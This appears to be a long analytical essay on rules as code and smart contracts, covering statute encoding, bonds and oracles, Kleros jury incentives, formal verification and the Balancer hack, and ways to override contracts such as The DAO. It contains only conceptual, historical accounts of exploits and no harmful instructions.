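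Each line of code can be traced to the legal text without being a word-for-word translation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a move from literal translation towards explicit strategies for interpreting the law. If a team decides in advance how to read an unclear phrase and writes the decision down, a later reviewer can challenge it.

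Decided cases are useful as tests because a court, not the programmer, has supplied the answers. A tester could enter the circumstances of a debtor who lived above the poverty line and whose student loan a court cancelled, then check whether the program reaches the same result. A website that relied on the poverty line would fail. Decided cases can't be used to test a new law that has none yet, and they cover only disputes that somebody thought worth taking to court. The tests also need a good mix of outcomes, since a program that always answers "yes" would pass three of the four tests on Wiles's rule about ties.

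Several teams can encode the same law independently and run their programs on the same facts. Where the results differ, either someone has made a mistake or the law leaves a choice open. The 52 speeding programs exposed such a choice, and a legislature would have to define what counts as a single offence before anyone automated the fines. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence. Thirteen of the 15 bankruptcy websites were wrong, and several shared the same mistake, so a majority vote could easily have confirmed it.

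A computer can also generate test cases. For each condition in a program, it looks for one set of inputs that meets the condition and another that does not, to cover as many branches as possible. *CUTECat* describes a tool that does this for Catala programs. If the programmer of the invented benefit had specified that no payment may fall below zero, such a tool could find a two-child family with an income of 6,001, for whom the formula gives −0.10. This method is good at finding crashes, conflicting exceptions and absurd amounts. It cannot determine whether 340 is the lawful payment for an ordinary family, so a person still has to work out the expected answer from the law.

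Publishing the code lets outsiders look for mistakes that everyone on the team missed. According to Robohub, Shay, Hartzog and their colleagues recommended publishing the code used for automated enforcement, together with a body to set standards. The people who lose money under a program have the strongest reason to examine it, but few of them can read code, and they start looking only after the harm is done. Australians who received false welfare debts under the Robodebt scheme were in that position. People also need a way to complain, which such systems rarely include, as Escher and colleagues note.

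### When the text and the code differ

Often there is no single program to check. In the United States, each organization that runs a benefits website encodes the rules for itself and updates its code whenever they change. Digital Government Hub says this adds to the potential for errors and inconsistencies. An official encoding would reduce the duplication and keep private suppliers from deciding what a rule means. OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) raises the latter concern, asking whether governments retain control over "the legal logic that governs digital state action". But once a government publishes an official program, people will want to know whether the program or the statute prevails when they conflict.

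A family has a disabled child whose name is missing from the disability register. The invented Act cancels the income reduction "if a child is disabled" and does not mention a register. The official program checks the register, so it pays the family 340 a month. A court reads the Act and decides that they should get 400.

If the text prevails, the family gets the missing 60, and the court's decision requires the agency to correct the program. This fits Witt and colleagues' view that courts decide what a statute means. It also fits the aims of Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey, whom COHUBICOL quotes as wanting code that is "traceable to the legislation" and adds no assumptions about procedure, such as a check of the register.

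The program is then only the government's opinion of what the law requires, so a taxpayer who pays exactly what the official calculator shows could later learn that he owed more. A fair system would at least spare him a penalty. The agency would also need staff with the power to overrule the program, and a way to find other people with the same problem, most of whom will never go to court.

If the code prevails, anyone who can run the program and knows the facts can learn the answer in advance. But the code's mistakes also become law. The family with an income of 7,000 would owe the state 100 a month, and the family missing from the register would have no claim to the other 60. Legislators would have to vote on code that most of them cannot read, and a programmer who fixed a bug would be amending the law. If the bankruptcy websites had this status, the poverty line would be the legal test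 of undue hardship even though Congress never adopted it.

Giving the code priority would not end arguments about meaning either. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Grimmelmann explores the idea that programmers and computers interpret programs much as lawyers and judges interpret laws. For instance, the same code can behave differently after an update to the programming language, and someone would have to decide which behaviour the legislature had enacted.

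A legislature could also give the English and code versions of a law equal force, as Canada does with the English and French texts of its federal statutes. Canadian courts look for a meaning that both texts support. That is harder with a program, because it gives one result for each set of facts and leaves a judge little to interpret. If the two versions conflicted, the judge would have to stretch the English to fit the code or declare the code wrong, and either way would be choosing one version over the other.

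For law that binds people, it is safer to treat the text as authoritative over the code, because a court can then correct a mistake without waiting for the legislature to amend a program. After such a ruling, a benefits agency can pay a family what it owes them. But if a smart contract has already sent the money to someone else, the ruling alone does not recover it.

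## How does a smart contract enforce an obligation, and where does its reach stop?

A smart contract can enforce a promise to pay by holding the money from the start. Most promises are to do something else, such as repair a roof, which a program cannot do. For these, the contract can only hold a deposit that the person loses if they break the promise. Whether this works depends on the size of the deposit, how likely someone is to report the failure, and how much it costs to corrupt the report.

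### One roof, from signature to payment

A café owner hires a contractor to replace her roof by 30 June. She will pay him by ordinary bank transfer. The agreement calls for thick insulation under the tiles, and thinner insulation would save him $6,000, so she asks him to lock up a bond of $10,000. They choose a surveyor as the oracle, and a programmer writes the terms into a smart contract:

```
if the surveyor reports "done":       send 10,000 to the contractor
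if the surveyor reports "not done":   send 10,000 to the owner
if no report arrives by 31 July:      send 10,000 to the contractor
```

Both parties have to trust the programmer or check the code themselves, because a wrong address in the second line would send the owner's money to a stranger.

The contractor then transfers 10,000 digital tokens to the smart contract. The company that issues the tokens promises to redeem each one for a dollar. Nobody can now move the tokens except as the three lines allow, so the owner no longer has to worry about whether the contractor will have $10,000 in July. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, compare this arrangement to escrow in a house purchase, where an agent holds the buyer's money until the inspection is over. Instead of relying on an agent, who might steal the money, the parties rely on the blockchain's validators to run the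 code and on the issuer to honour the tokens.

The program does nothing while the contractor works. In July the surveyor lifts a few tiles, measures the insulation and sends a signed report. The program checks that the signature matches the surveyor's key, but it cannot check that anyone inspected the insulation. Both parties trust the surveyor to be honest and competent, and to keep others from signing false reports with the key.

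The program then sends the tokens to one of the parties, and neither can reverse the payment. Under the third line, the contractor gets his bond back if no report arrives, so he could pay the surveyor not to send one. If that line favoured the owner instead, she would have the same temptation.

Some contracts need no bond. Werbach and Cornell describe an insurer who owes a farmer a lump sum if the temperature exceeds 100 degrees for more than five days in a row. Both sides provide the money in advance, and the program reads the daily high from a weather website and pays when the condition is met. Because the obligation is itself a payment, the program can perform it and the insurer has no opportunity to refuse, whereas the roofing contractor has made a promise he can still break. Werbach and Cornell compare the insurance contract to balancing a pail of water on top of a door. The person who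 puts it there has arranged for whoever comes in next to be soaked, rather than promised to soak them.

### When a bond deters

Call the bond D, the contractor's gain from breach G, and the probability that the surveyor reports a breach p. If he fits the thin insulation and takes his chances, he loses D with probability p, so his average loss is pD. Alternatively, he can spend B on corrupting the surveyor and keep his bond. He will choose the cheaper option, so breach pays if:

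G > min(pD, B)

With a bond of 10,000 and a gain of 6,000, the results are:

| Chance of a report (p) | Average loss (pD) | Cost of corruption (B) | Average profit from breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7,000 | 20,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.7 | 7,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

At p = 0.7, breach does not pay unless the contractor can bribe the surveyor for less than 6,000. At p = 0.5, breach pays even if the surveyor is incorruptible. The owner could deter it by asking for a bond larger than G/p, or 12,000, but a larger bond does not help if the surveyor accepts a small enough bribe. With a bribe of 4,000, the contractor makes 2,000 from the breach whether his bond is 10,000 or a million.

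This calculation assumes that the contractor cares only about money, that he treats a 50% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 5,000, and that he faces no other penalty. A real contractor might also lose customers, get sued or go to prison for bribery, so a smaller bond could deter him.

Other assumptions make the bond look stronger than it is. In the formula, the contractor pays the bribe in advance, but he might wait to see whether the surveyor finds the thin insulation. If p is 0.7 and the bribe costs 8,000, he then pays it only 70% of the time, for an average of 5,600, so breach is profitable even though pD and B are both above 6,000.

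The formula also assumes that honest contractors always get their bonds back. If the surveyor wrongly reports good work as bad 15% of the time, an honest contractor loses 1,500 on average. Ignoring bribes, a cheating contractor loses 7,000 on average at p = 0.7. This is only 5,500 more than the honest contractor loses, so cheating is profitable if it saves 6,000.

The owner may be dishonest too. She receives 10,000 if the report is bad, so she has a reason to bribe the surveyor. The contract could send forfeited bonds to a charity instead, but then a cheated owner would get no compensation.

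Hiring three surveyors and following the majority makes corruption harder, because a briber needs two of them, but it may not catch more cheats. If each surveyor independently has a 70% chance of finding the thin insulation, the majority finds it 78% of the time, but if each has a 50% chance, the majority also finds it 50% of the time. If one surveyor's finding were enough to forfeit the bond, that 50% would rise to 87.5%. However, an honest contractor could then lose the bond through a mistake by any of the three, and an owner who wanted the bond would need to bribe only one.

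### What the program cannot reach

A smart contract controls only the assets people have placed in its custody. The roofing program can take the 10,000 but not the contractor's van or the money in his bank account. Werbach and Cornell note that a smart contract could not force a builder to build a house or carry a painting to its buyer's home.

Connected devices extend this reach a little. Szabo's car loan program could give the bank control of the keys. *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) describes lenders who already disable cars remotely as soon as a borrower misses a payment. The device can stop the car, but it cannot make the borrower pay, and without a car the borrower may find it harder to get to work and earn the money.

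Locking up money is also expensive. If the contractor could otherwise earn or save 8% a year on his 10,000, a six-month bond costs him 400. With ten such jobs at once, he has 100,000 locked up. He will probably add the expense to his prices, and a small firm without spare cash could not bid at all. Werbach and Cornell observe that traders in financial derivatives usually avoid funding every transaction in advance because they want to keep their money available for other deals.

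A bond large enough to deter cheating may still be too small to cover the damage that cheating causes. The bond is more than the 6,000 the contractor would save by cheating, but if the bad roof causes 30,000 of damage to the café's kitchen, it covers only a third of that.

A smart contract also depends on getting true facts into the program. A temperature is fairly easy to report, though the parties still have to trust the website that reports it. Other questions require judgement. Cyberjustice's *Kleros*, a statement by an online arbitration service of that name, contrasts a chicken's weight with whether the chicken should win a beauty pageant. Whether the insulation is 20 centimetres thick is like the first question, and whether the roof shows "good workmanship" is more like the second.

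Even with better cryptography, a smart contract still needs someone to report honestly on what the parties did. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) describes a system for a buyer and a seller who want to keep their terms private. The parties lock up the price, and an independent evaluator collects data on what the seller delivered. A protected part of a computer processor uses the data to calculate a compliance ratio between 0 and 1. If the price is 10,000 and the ratio is 0.8, the smart contract pays the seller 8,000 and returns 2,000 to the buyer. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, links the result to the registered agreement without publishing its terms.

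Liu and Green apply the design to rental deposits, which landlords and tenants often argue about. If the evaluator records a badly scratched floor as undamaged, the system will protect the false record from tampering and divide the deposit accordingly.

### Terms that people leave open

In the roofing program, every clause is defined in advance and then enforced. Levy argues that people also use contracts in other ways, such as including terms that no court would enforce. Employers put non-compete clauses in contracts even where state law often makes them void, and couples sign agreements with a financial penalty for infidelity. These clauses influence behaviour because people believe them or want to state what they expect of each other. If a worker had deposited a bond as a promise not to join a competitor and then joined one, a program would take the bond even though a court would have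 thrown the clause out.

People also leave terms vague on purpose. Levy cites a 1963 study in which Stewart Macaulay interviewed businessmen and found that they planned many deals loosely and relied on reputation and the hope of further business. Negotiating over every remote possibility could delay a sale or suggest distrust. Levy concedes that companies now have more lawyers and standard forms, but says later research supports the importance of business relationships.

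Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, gives an economic explanation. A company hiring a sales agent cannot list everything the agent should do over several years, so the contract requires "commercially reasonable efforts". This phrase costs little to draft, and a court can later decide what was reasonable from what happened. The company accepts some risk of a lawsuit to avoid the expense of predicting the future. If the contract is written in code, the parties must pay to work out the agent's duties in advance, and their predictions may turn out to be wrong.

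Sklaroff's best example is a dispute between two blockchain companies, Ripple and R3. R3 agreed to help Ripple enter the banking industry and to negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership. In return, it received an option to buy five billion of Ripple's XRP tokens at $0.0085 each. By September 2017 the price was about $0.20, which made the option worth around a billion dollars. The companies sued each other. R3 wanted to enforce the option, and Ripple wanted to cancel it, claiming that R3 had not kept its side of the deal.

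R3 was publicly promoting smart contracts to banks, and a smart contract would have let it exercise the option at once. But Sklaroff doubts Ripple would have agreed to an automatic payout without defining everything R3 had to do first, and nobody could turn "good faith" into code.

People also choose not to enforce the terms they have. Suppose a supplier sends poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer 60 extra days to pay. Sklaroff says the two can agree on this by telephone if they have an ordinary contract, but with a smart contract they must write a new one unless they foresaw the need for such a change. Werbach and Cornell also say that programmers have to include any flexibility at the outset.

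This objection is weaker than the one about vague terms. A programmer can add a function that lets the two parties, signing together, move a deadline or divide the money however they like. That function would cover the 60 days and most other acts of forgiveness, without anyone having to foresee them. It would not help if only one party wanted the change. A contractor delayed by a month of storms would still depend on the owner's goodwill, whereas a court might excuse him.

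Levy acknowledges that smart contracts could also help the many people who never enforce their rights because going to court costs too much. But the same cost gives poor debtors some leeway, since a creditor may not bother to pursue a payment that is a week late. Debtors would lose that leeway under a smart contract, which would enforce the deadline every time.

### Automating part of a contract

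Hybrid contracts address many of these objections by automating some clauses and leaving the rest to people. Sklaroff expects companies to use smart contracts for parts of a transaction and ordinary agreements for the wider relationship. The legal scholar Gregory Klass likewise notes that two businesses might sign a legal contract that governs their use of a smart contract.

Sklaroff finds a precedent in electronic data interchange, a technology from around 1970 that lets companies' computers exchange orders and other business documents. Its promoters expected computers to negotiate and form contracts on their own. Instead, companies signed ordinary agreements about how to use the technology, and their managers sorted out problems with each other. Scholars whom Sklaroff cites found no reported lawsuit in about four decades over a contract formed through electronic data interchange. The systems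 were expensive and tied particular companies together, which also discouraged them from suing each other.

For the roof, the code could hold the bond and apply the deadlines, while an arbitrator decides whether the work was good and whether storms excused a delay. Werbach and Cornell describe combining the two through a multisignature contract, which has three keys and requires any two to release the money. The owner and contractor both sign if they agree, and the arbitrator signs with one of them if they don't.

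This design allows forgiveness and can handle vague terms. Werbach and Cornell object that relying on an arbitrator gives up the decentralized trust that a blockchain makes possible. That is true, but the first version also relied on a trusted person, the surveyor, who had less room to consider the circumstances. The arbitrator cannot take the money alone, though he could take it together with either party. The bond binds the contractor only if the contractor cannot control the arbitrator.

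Some clauses suit automation better than others. Levy considers a stock trade a better candidate than a personal service, partly because a computer can verify the trade. But she notes that the parties to a complex financial contract may do best to leave it incomplete.

### Jurors who are paid to agree

Kleros tries to provide an arbitrator without asking the parties to trust any particular person, by recruiting a jury of strangers online. *An Efficient and Decentralized Blockchain-based Commercial Alternative (Full Version)* (2022) describes how this would work for a marketplace. A dissatisfied buyer presses a button and pays the jurors' fees into the smart contract that handles the dispute. Kleros then draws jurors at random from volunteers for that type of case, and the jurors examine the evidence and vote.

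*Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, describes how Kleros chooses and rewards jurors. Volunteers stake Kleros's own tokens, and those who stake more are more likely to be drawn. Each juror submits a concealed vote and reveals it later, and the option with the most votes wins. Jurors who voted for it share the fees and take the stakes of those who did not. Each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so a panel of three becomes seven and then 15. A briber who bought a majority of the first panel with two jurors would need four on the second and eight on the third.

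Without the penalties, anonymous jurors would have little reason to do the work. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out that jurors on a fixed fee could vote at random without reading the evidence. Penalties for disagreeing with the majority give them a reason to look for an answer that others will also choose. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked where and when two people would try to meet in New York if they could not communicate. Many would choose an obvious place and time, such as Times Square at noon. Kleros relies on the honest and fair answer being the obvious choice in a dispute.

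Hochgürtel and Eidenmüller (2026) reject this assumption in their post *Guessing Is Not Judging*. They argue that if the right answer were obvious, the parties would probably have settled, and that jurors may converge on a popular prejudice or a simple compromise instead of the truth.

Suppose a juror earns 30 for voting with the majority and loses 30 otherwise. The evidence convinces her that the contractor did good work, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will side with the café owner. On average, she would earn 12 by voting for the owner, against her own judgement, and lose 12 by voting for the contractor.

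The argument is strong for hard cases, but more disputes are easy than it implies. A contractor who never turned up might still fight for his bond, hoping the owner will give up. Jurors could agree on that case fairly easily. They are more likely to go wrong over what counts as "good workmanship". Sklaroff adds that changing groups of online decision-makers do not build stable interpretations as courts do, so parties cannot use earlier decisions to predict the next one.

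Most of the evidence on how Kleros has worked is about its use. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* reports that Kleros had "allegedly" settled more than a thousand disputes by 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) calls it the most active dispute resolution platform on Ethereum, with cases about escrow, insurance and which tokens belong on a list. A competitor, Aragon Court, had decided fewer than 50 disputes, and many other projects had failed or never started.

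The accuracy of systems like Kleros is harder to establish. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no empirical study of Kleros's error rate, and *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) still listed the results of such systems among its research questions.

More recent evidence comes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange that sends some customer complaints to Kleros. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer post by Kleros's founder and two colleagues, reports a test of language models on 99 of these cases. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 changed 11 decisions, ten of them in the company's favour.

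The experiment has no independent record of who deserved to win, so it cannot show whether the jurors or any of the models were right. But it suggests that replacing jurors with a model would give a company a new way to influence the oracle, by choosing the model that tends to favour it.

Kleros (2026) reports research on reducing the stake that honest jurors risk in ambiguous cases while discouraging "lazy voting", or voting without examining the evidence carefully. Both aims address weaknesses that the critics describe.

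Corruption is a more serious danger when large sums depend on one answer. Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, sends disputed bets to a vote of people who hold a token called UMA. Unlike Kleros, it has no randomly drawn jury, and votes count in proportion to the tokens each person holds. *Accord* reports that in March 2025 someone with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market. A person who already owns the votes has nobody to bribe, so B may be only the fall in the value of his tokens if people lose confidence in the system. Hardly anyone would do this over one roofing bond, but if thousands of bonds depended on the same vote, the gain from controlling it could exceed the cost.

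Even an honest jury can award only the money the smart contract holds. If the café owner wins the 10,000 bond but has suffered 30,000 in damage, she has to pursue the contractor elsewhere for the other 20,000. An ordinary arbitral award would help her, because courts in more than 170 jurisdictions can enforce one under the New York Convention of 1958. Kleros maintains that its process can produce binding arbitration, but if Hochgürtel is right that its decisions are not arbitral awards, the owner would have to prove her case again in court.

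## Can a smart contract be proved correct?

The café owner and her contractor had to trust the programmer who wrote their roofing contract or check the code themselves. They could also ask for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Smart contracts suit this method well because they are often short, they hold money, and mistakes in them are hard to fix. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, had proofs about some of its code and still lost more than $120 million in November 2025.

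### One invariant for a token

A token contract keeps a table of how many tokens each person owns. This simple one has two functions:

```
transfer(from, to, x):
    fail unless "from" has signed
    fail unless balance[from] is at least x
    balance[from] = balance[from] − x
    balance[to] = balance[to] + x

mint(to, x):
    fail unless the issuer has signed
    balance[to] = balance[to] + x
    supply = supply + x
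```

The issuer starts with 100 tokens, and the recorded supply is 100. An invariant is a statement that stays true whatever users do. The obvious one here is that the balances add up to the supply. If they didn't, tokens would have appeared from nowhere or vanished.

Testing cannot establish that the balances always add up to the supply, because users could make transfers in endlessly many sequences. A proof needs to check each function only once. Suppose the sum of all balances equals the supply before a transfer. The transfer takes x from one balance and adds x to another, so neither the sum nor the supply changes. If one of the contract's checks fails, Ethereum cancels the whole transaction. Minting adds x to both the sum and the supply. The two are equal at the start and both functions keep them equal, so they remain equal after any number of calls in any order.

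Now suppose the programmer had written the transfer differently, working out both new balances before saving either:

```
a = balance[from] − x
b = balance[to] + x
balance[from] = a
balance[to] = b
```

This works when Alice sends tokens to Bob. But if Alice has 30 tokens and sends 10 to herself, the program calculates 20 and 40, saves the 20 and then replaces it with the 40. She has gained 10 tokens, but the supply is unchanged. A tester who tried only transfers between different people would miss this. Someone writing out the proof would get stuck, because "takes x from one balance and adds x to another" assumes two separate balances.

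The invariant doesn't rule out theft, though. Without the line in the first version that requires the sender's signature, anyone could move Alice's tokens into their own account. The balances would still add up to the supply, so the same proof would still hold.

### Letting a computer check

Real contracts have too many cases to work through comfortably by hand. A symbolic execution tool runs the code with letters in place of numbers. Wherever the code branches, the tool follows each branch and records the condition for taking it. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to look for values that would break the invariant at the end. For the faulty transfer, the solver would return a case in which the sender and the recipient are the same person.

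If the solver can rule out such values on every path, the result is a proof. But a loop with no fixed limit has infinitely many paths, so the tool may have to stop after a certain number of rounds. Multiplying and dividing unknown numbers is also hard for solvers, which may run out of time without an answer.

Model checking treats a contract as a set of states and examines every state that it can reach. This is useful for questions about the order of events. The roofing contract is always either waiting for the bond, holding it or finished, so a model checker could quickly confirm that it never pays out the bond twice. It could also reveal that the money might stay in the contract long after 31 July, because a program on Ethereum does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction. A token with a million users has far too many states to examine. The person running the check might limit the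 model to three users with at most five tokens each, but would then miss a fault that needs a fourth user.

Theorem proving avoids that limit. A person writes the argument in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step. The argument about S holds for any number of users, and a proof assistant would accept it once somebody had written it out in full. Proving a large contract correct takes a lot of skilled work. A contract might also be correct even if nobody finds a proof.

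### Balancer's rounding error

People who deposit money in a Balancer pool receive pool tokens, which are shares in the pool's holdings. Traders can swap one currency for another with the pool. Ethereum contracts calculate in whole numbers, so they have to round fractions up or down. *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), by Certora, a firm that had verified some of Balancer's code, traces the loss to a calculation that rounded down the amount a trader was taking out when it should have rounded up, so the pool charged the trader slightly too little.

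This usually cost the pool almost nothing. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 makes little difference, but rounding 1.9 down to 1 loses nearly half. The attackers found a way to make the error large enough to exploit, and drained pools on nine blockchain networks. ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack* reports that Balancer's developers also blamed the rounding.

Four firms had audited parts of the code, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) of OpenZeppelin, one of the four. In the version OpenZeppelin read in early 2021, the developers had commented that the rounding caused no error unless later code replaced a certain function. In July 2021 they began adding pools that replaced that function. OpenZeppelin's second audit ended on 10 September and covered changes to the older pools. Ten days later, the developers added the type of pool that made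 up most of the attackers' targets.

Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) shows how close another auditor came to catching the vulnerability. In April 2021 the firm's staff found several similar rounding faults with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. In October 2021 they reported what turned out to be the same vulnerability in a different type of pool. They marked it "undetermined severity" because they could not tell whether anyone could exploit it there, and recommended fuzzing the rounding of every calculation. In September 2022 they reviewed the type of pool that was later attacked, but the agreed scope left out the mathematical library that contained the problem.

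In 2022 Certora went further than an audit by proving that users' pool tokens never add up to more than the recorded supply, and that nobody can create pool tokens without adding to the pool's assets. The first property is close to the invariant in the token example and has the same weakness. Suppose a pool holds $1,000 and has issued 100 pool tokens, so each is worth $10. If attackers take out $900 through underpriced trades, each token is then worth $1. Both properties still hold, because the pool still has 100 tokens and nobody has created any more.

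Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the fault, and both seem obvious now. One is that a trader who swaps one currency for another and back should never end up with more than he started with. The other is that no user's action should reduce the value of a pool token, as the $900 theft does. Certora also acknowledges that simplifying the pool's mathematics made its proofs easier but could hide small errors that build up. Even the right property might therefore have passed if Certora had checked it against a simplified version.

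All three firms were explaining their own work after a disaster, and each had an interest in showing that the fault lay outside what it had agreed to check. But their accounts are consistent with one another. No firm had the job of checking whether an old assumption about rounding still held for the new pools.

Depositors got only part of their money back. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, a proposal on Balancer's forum, put the funds that rescuers recovered at about $8 million, plus $19.7 million that another project, StakeWise, was returning separately. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reported that Balancer Labs, the company behind the exchange, announced in March 2026 that it would wind down.

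### What a proof takes for granted

Even with a complete specification, a proof covers only the contract. A programmer could prove that the roofing contract pays the owner whenever the surveyor reports "not done", but not that the surveyor inspected the roof. He could also prove that a lending contract never lends more than 80% of the reported price of a borrower's collateral. If someone buys enough of that collateral to push its price up for a few minutes, the contract will lend far too much without breaking the rule.

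Contracts also call other contracts, and whoever writes the proof has to assume something about how those behave. One well-known type of fault occurs when the called contract calls back before the first has updated its records. This happened in the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum.

A smart contract depends on a compiler, which translates its readable code into instructions for the blockchain, and on the validators' software, which runs those instructions. A proof about the readable code holds for the deployed program only if both work properly. The faulty Bitcoin release that split the record in 2013 was a failure of this underlying software, and no proof about an individual payment would have prevented it.

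### Bugs, stolen keys and deception

Faults in code cause most incidents but a small share of the money lost. The security firm Hacken put cryptocurrency losses in 2025 at about $4 billion, of which errors in smart contract code caused $512 million, or 13%. One theft from Bybit, an exchange, made up nearly $1.5 billion of the total. Without it, code errors would account for about a fifth of the losses.

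For the second quarter of 2026, Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributes 44 of 67 incidents to contract bugs, but only about 11% of the losses. Failures of access control and operations, such as compromised keys, caused 88%. CertiK (2026), another security firm, found a similar pattern in the first half of the year. The averages in the last column follow from its totals:

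| Cause | Losses | Incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet compromise | $444.5 million | 33 | $13.5 million |
| Phishing | $366.3 million | 63 | $5.8 million |
| Code vulnerability | $151.6 million | 204 | $0.7 million |

A proof that only Alice's key can move Alice's tokens does not help her once somebody has tricked her into handing over the key.

The categories are not always clearly separated. Hacken (2026) lists Resolv Labs, a project with 18 audits, among the smart contract incidents of the first quarter, but attributes its $25 million loss to a compromised key. Hacken and CertiK both sell audits, so they have a reason to find that the main danger lies outside the code they audit. But CoinGecko, a site that tracks cryptocurrency prices, arrived at a similar share. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Lost $3.63B to Exploits Since 2025* (2026) reports CoinGecko's finding that flaws in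 code within an audit's scope cost $396 million between January 2025 and July 2026, about 11% of the total.

CoinGecko also found that 147 of the 245 attacks hit platforms that had been audited. That figure means little unless we know how many of the platforms that escaped attack had also been audited. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by linking nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025.

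In a simple comparison, the audited projects were more likely to be hacked. Complicated projects face more risk, so they may be more likely to buy an audit. Landsman and colleagues therefore compared audited projects with similar unaudited ones and, in a separate test, used an FBI warning that increased demand for audits. They still found no reliable link between audits and fewer breaches. Projects that used top-tier auditors did have fewer breaches, as did those with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults.

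That is some evidence that good checking helps, although careful developers may be more likely to choose well-known auditors. "Top-tier" refers to a firm's market share and visibility, which is a rough measure of quality. Comparing contracts with and without formal proofs would have the same problem as this study of audits, since teams that pay for a proof probably take more care in other ways.

Figures on losses also leave out prevented thefts. OpenZeppelin says it has found more than 700 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities before release. This is the firm's own count, and nobody knows how many of the vulnerabilities a thief would have found.

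### Smaller contracts and shared parts

The best reason for optimism is that many contracts meant to bind someone could be simple. A bond or a spending ceiling needs addition, a deadline and a list of people who may sign, so it is much closer to the token example than to Balancer's trading formula. A programmer could fit a list of most of the possible failures on one page, and a solver could check the contract for them.

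Balancer's developers had redesigned and simplified the exchange before the attack, setting an explicit rounding direction for every calculation, and Trail of Bits confirmed that the new version did not have the fault. It did have other faults at first, and Trail of Bits listed 21 findings in its review, including three ways to drain the central vault. Certora has also checked that a trader cannot gain by swapping back and forth, but only on a simplified pool, because the real vault was too complex for its prover. Since the attack, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), Balancer has added limits that restrict pools to valid economic conditions. Such limits can contain the damage from an undetected fault.

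Developers can also prove a component once and use it in thousands of contracts, but sharing a component also spreads its faults. Cetus, another exchange, lost $223 million in May 2025 after three audits. Yellow's *Web3's Security Crisis In 2026* (2026) traces the loss to a failed overflow check in an outside mathematical library. An overflow occurs when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. Solvers are good at finding overflows, but someone has to run a solver on the library. Balancer's mistake is harder to guard against because its rounding was harmless in the pools it was written for. Anyone who reuses a proved component has to check that the assumptions behind the proof still hold in the new contract.

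Language models could reduce the work of theorem proving by drafting the steps. A proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow, so the model's mistakes waste time but do not produce a false proof. Mistakes are much more dangerous in translating statutes, where GPT-4's errors ran without any warning in Wiles's test. But the proof assistant does not check whether the specification covers everything the contract should do. A model could propose that the balances must add up to the supply and prove it correctly, yet omit the requirement that a transfer needs the owner's signature. Someone who knows what the contract is for would still have to check the list of properties for omissions.

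## Who can change or stop the code once it runs?

A proof covers only the code that somebody checked, and many smart contracts allow that code to be replaced later. If the roofing contractor could rewrite the line that sends his $10,000 bond to the café owner, the bond would not constrain him, however good the proof. Even if no key can change the contract, the people who run the blockchain can agree to change what happens to the money. They have done so several times since 2016, mostly to stop or reverse thefts.

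### Five ways to override a contract

An upgradeable contract usually consists of two programs. Users deal with the first, called a proxy, which keeps the same address and holds the money and records. The proxy takes its instructions from a second program at another address. Whoever holds the upgrade key can point the proxy to a different program, whose rules then apply to everyone's money. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (2024) classes it as a defect if a single signature can do this, because anyone who steals that key controls the contract.

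A pause function stops payments without redirecting them. An emergency council is a small group that jointly holds powers like these and can use them without a wider vote. Other projects leave changes to their token holders, who usually get one vote per token. Such a project is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), and smart contracts hold its treasury and count its votes. The last method, a fork, changes the rules of the blockchain itself. Validators install new software that makes an exception to the old rules, so a fork can affect even a contract that has no upgrade key.

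| Override | Who must agree | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade key | The holder, or a set number of joint holders | One transaction, unless the code imposes a delay |
| Pause function | The person or group that the code names | One transaction |
| Emergency council | A set number of members, such as nine of 12 | Hours or days, mostly spent deciding |
| Token vote | Usually the owners of most of the tokens voted | Usually days or weeks |
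| Fork | Enough validators to run the new software | Usually days or weeks |

### The DAO

The best-known override took place on Ethereum in 2016 and involved The DAO, an investment fund without managers whose members put in ether and voted on what to finance. A member who disagreed with the others could leave and take her share into a new fund of the same kind. The code for leaving paid out ether before reducing the member's balance.

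As a simplified example, suppose a member has 10 ether in the fund and uses her own program to withdraw them. When the 10 ether arrive, her program immediately requests another withdrawal. The fund has not yet deducted the first 10 from her balance, so it pays another 10. In June 2016 an attacker used this fault to take about 3.6 million ether. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, puts the loss at $50–60 million, a third of the fund's capital.

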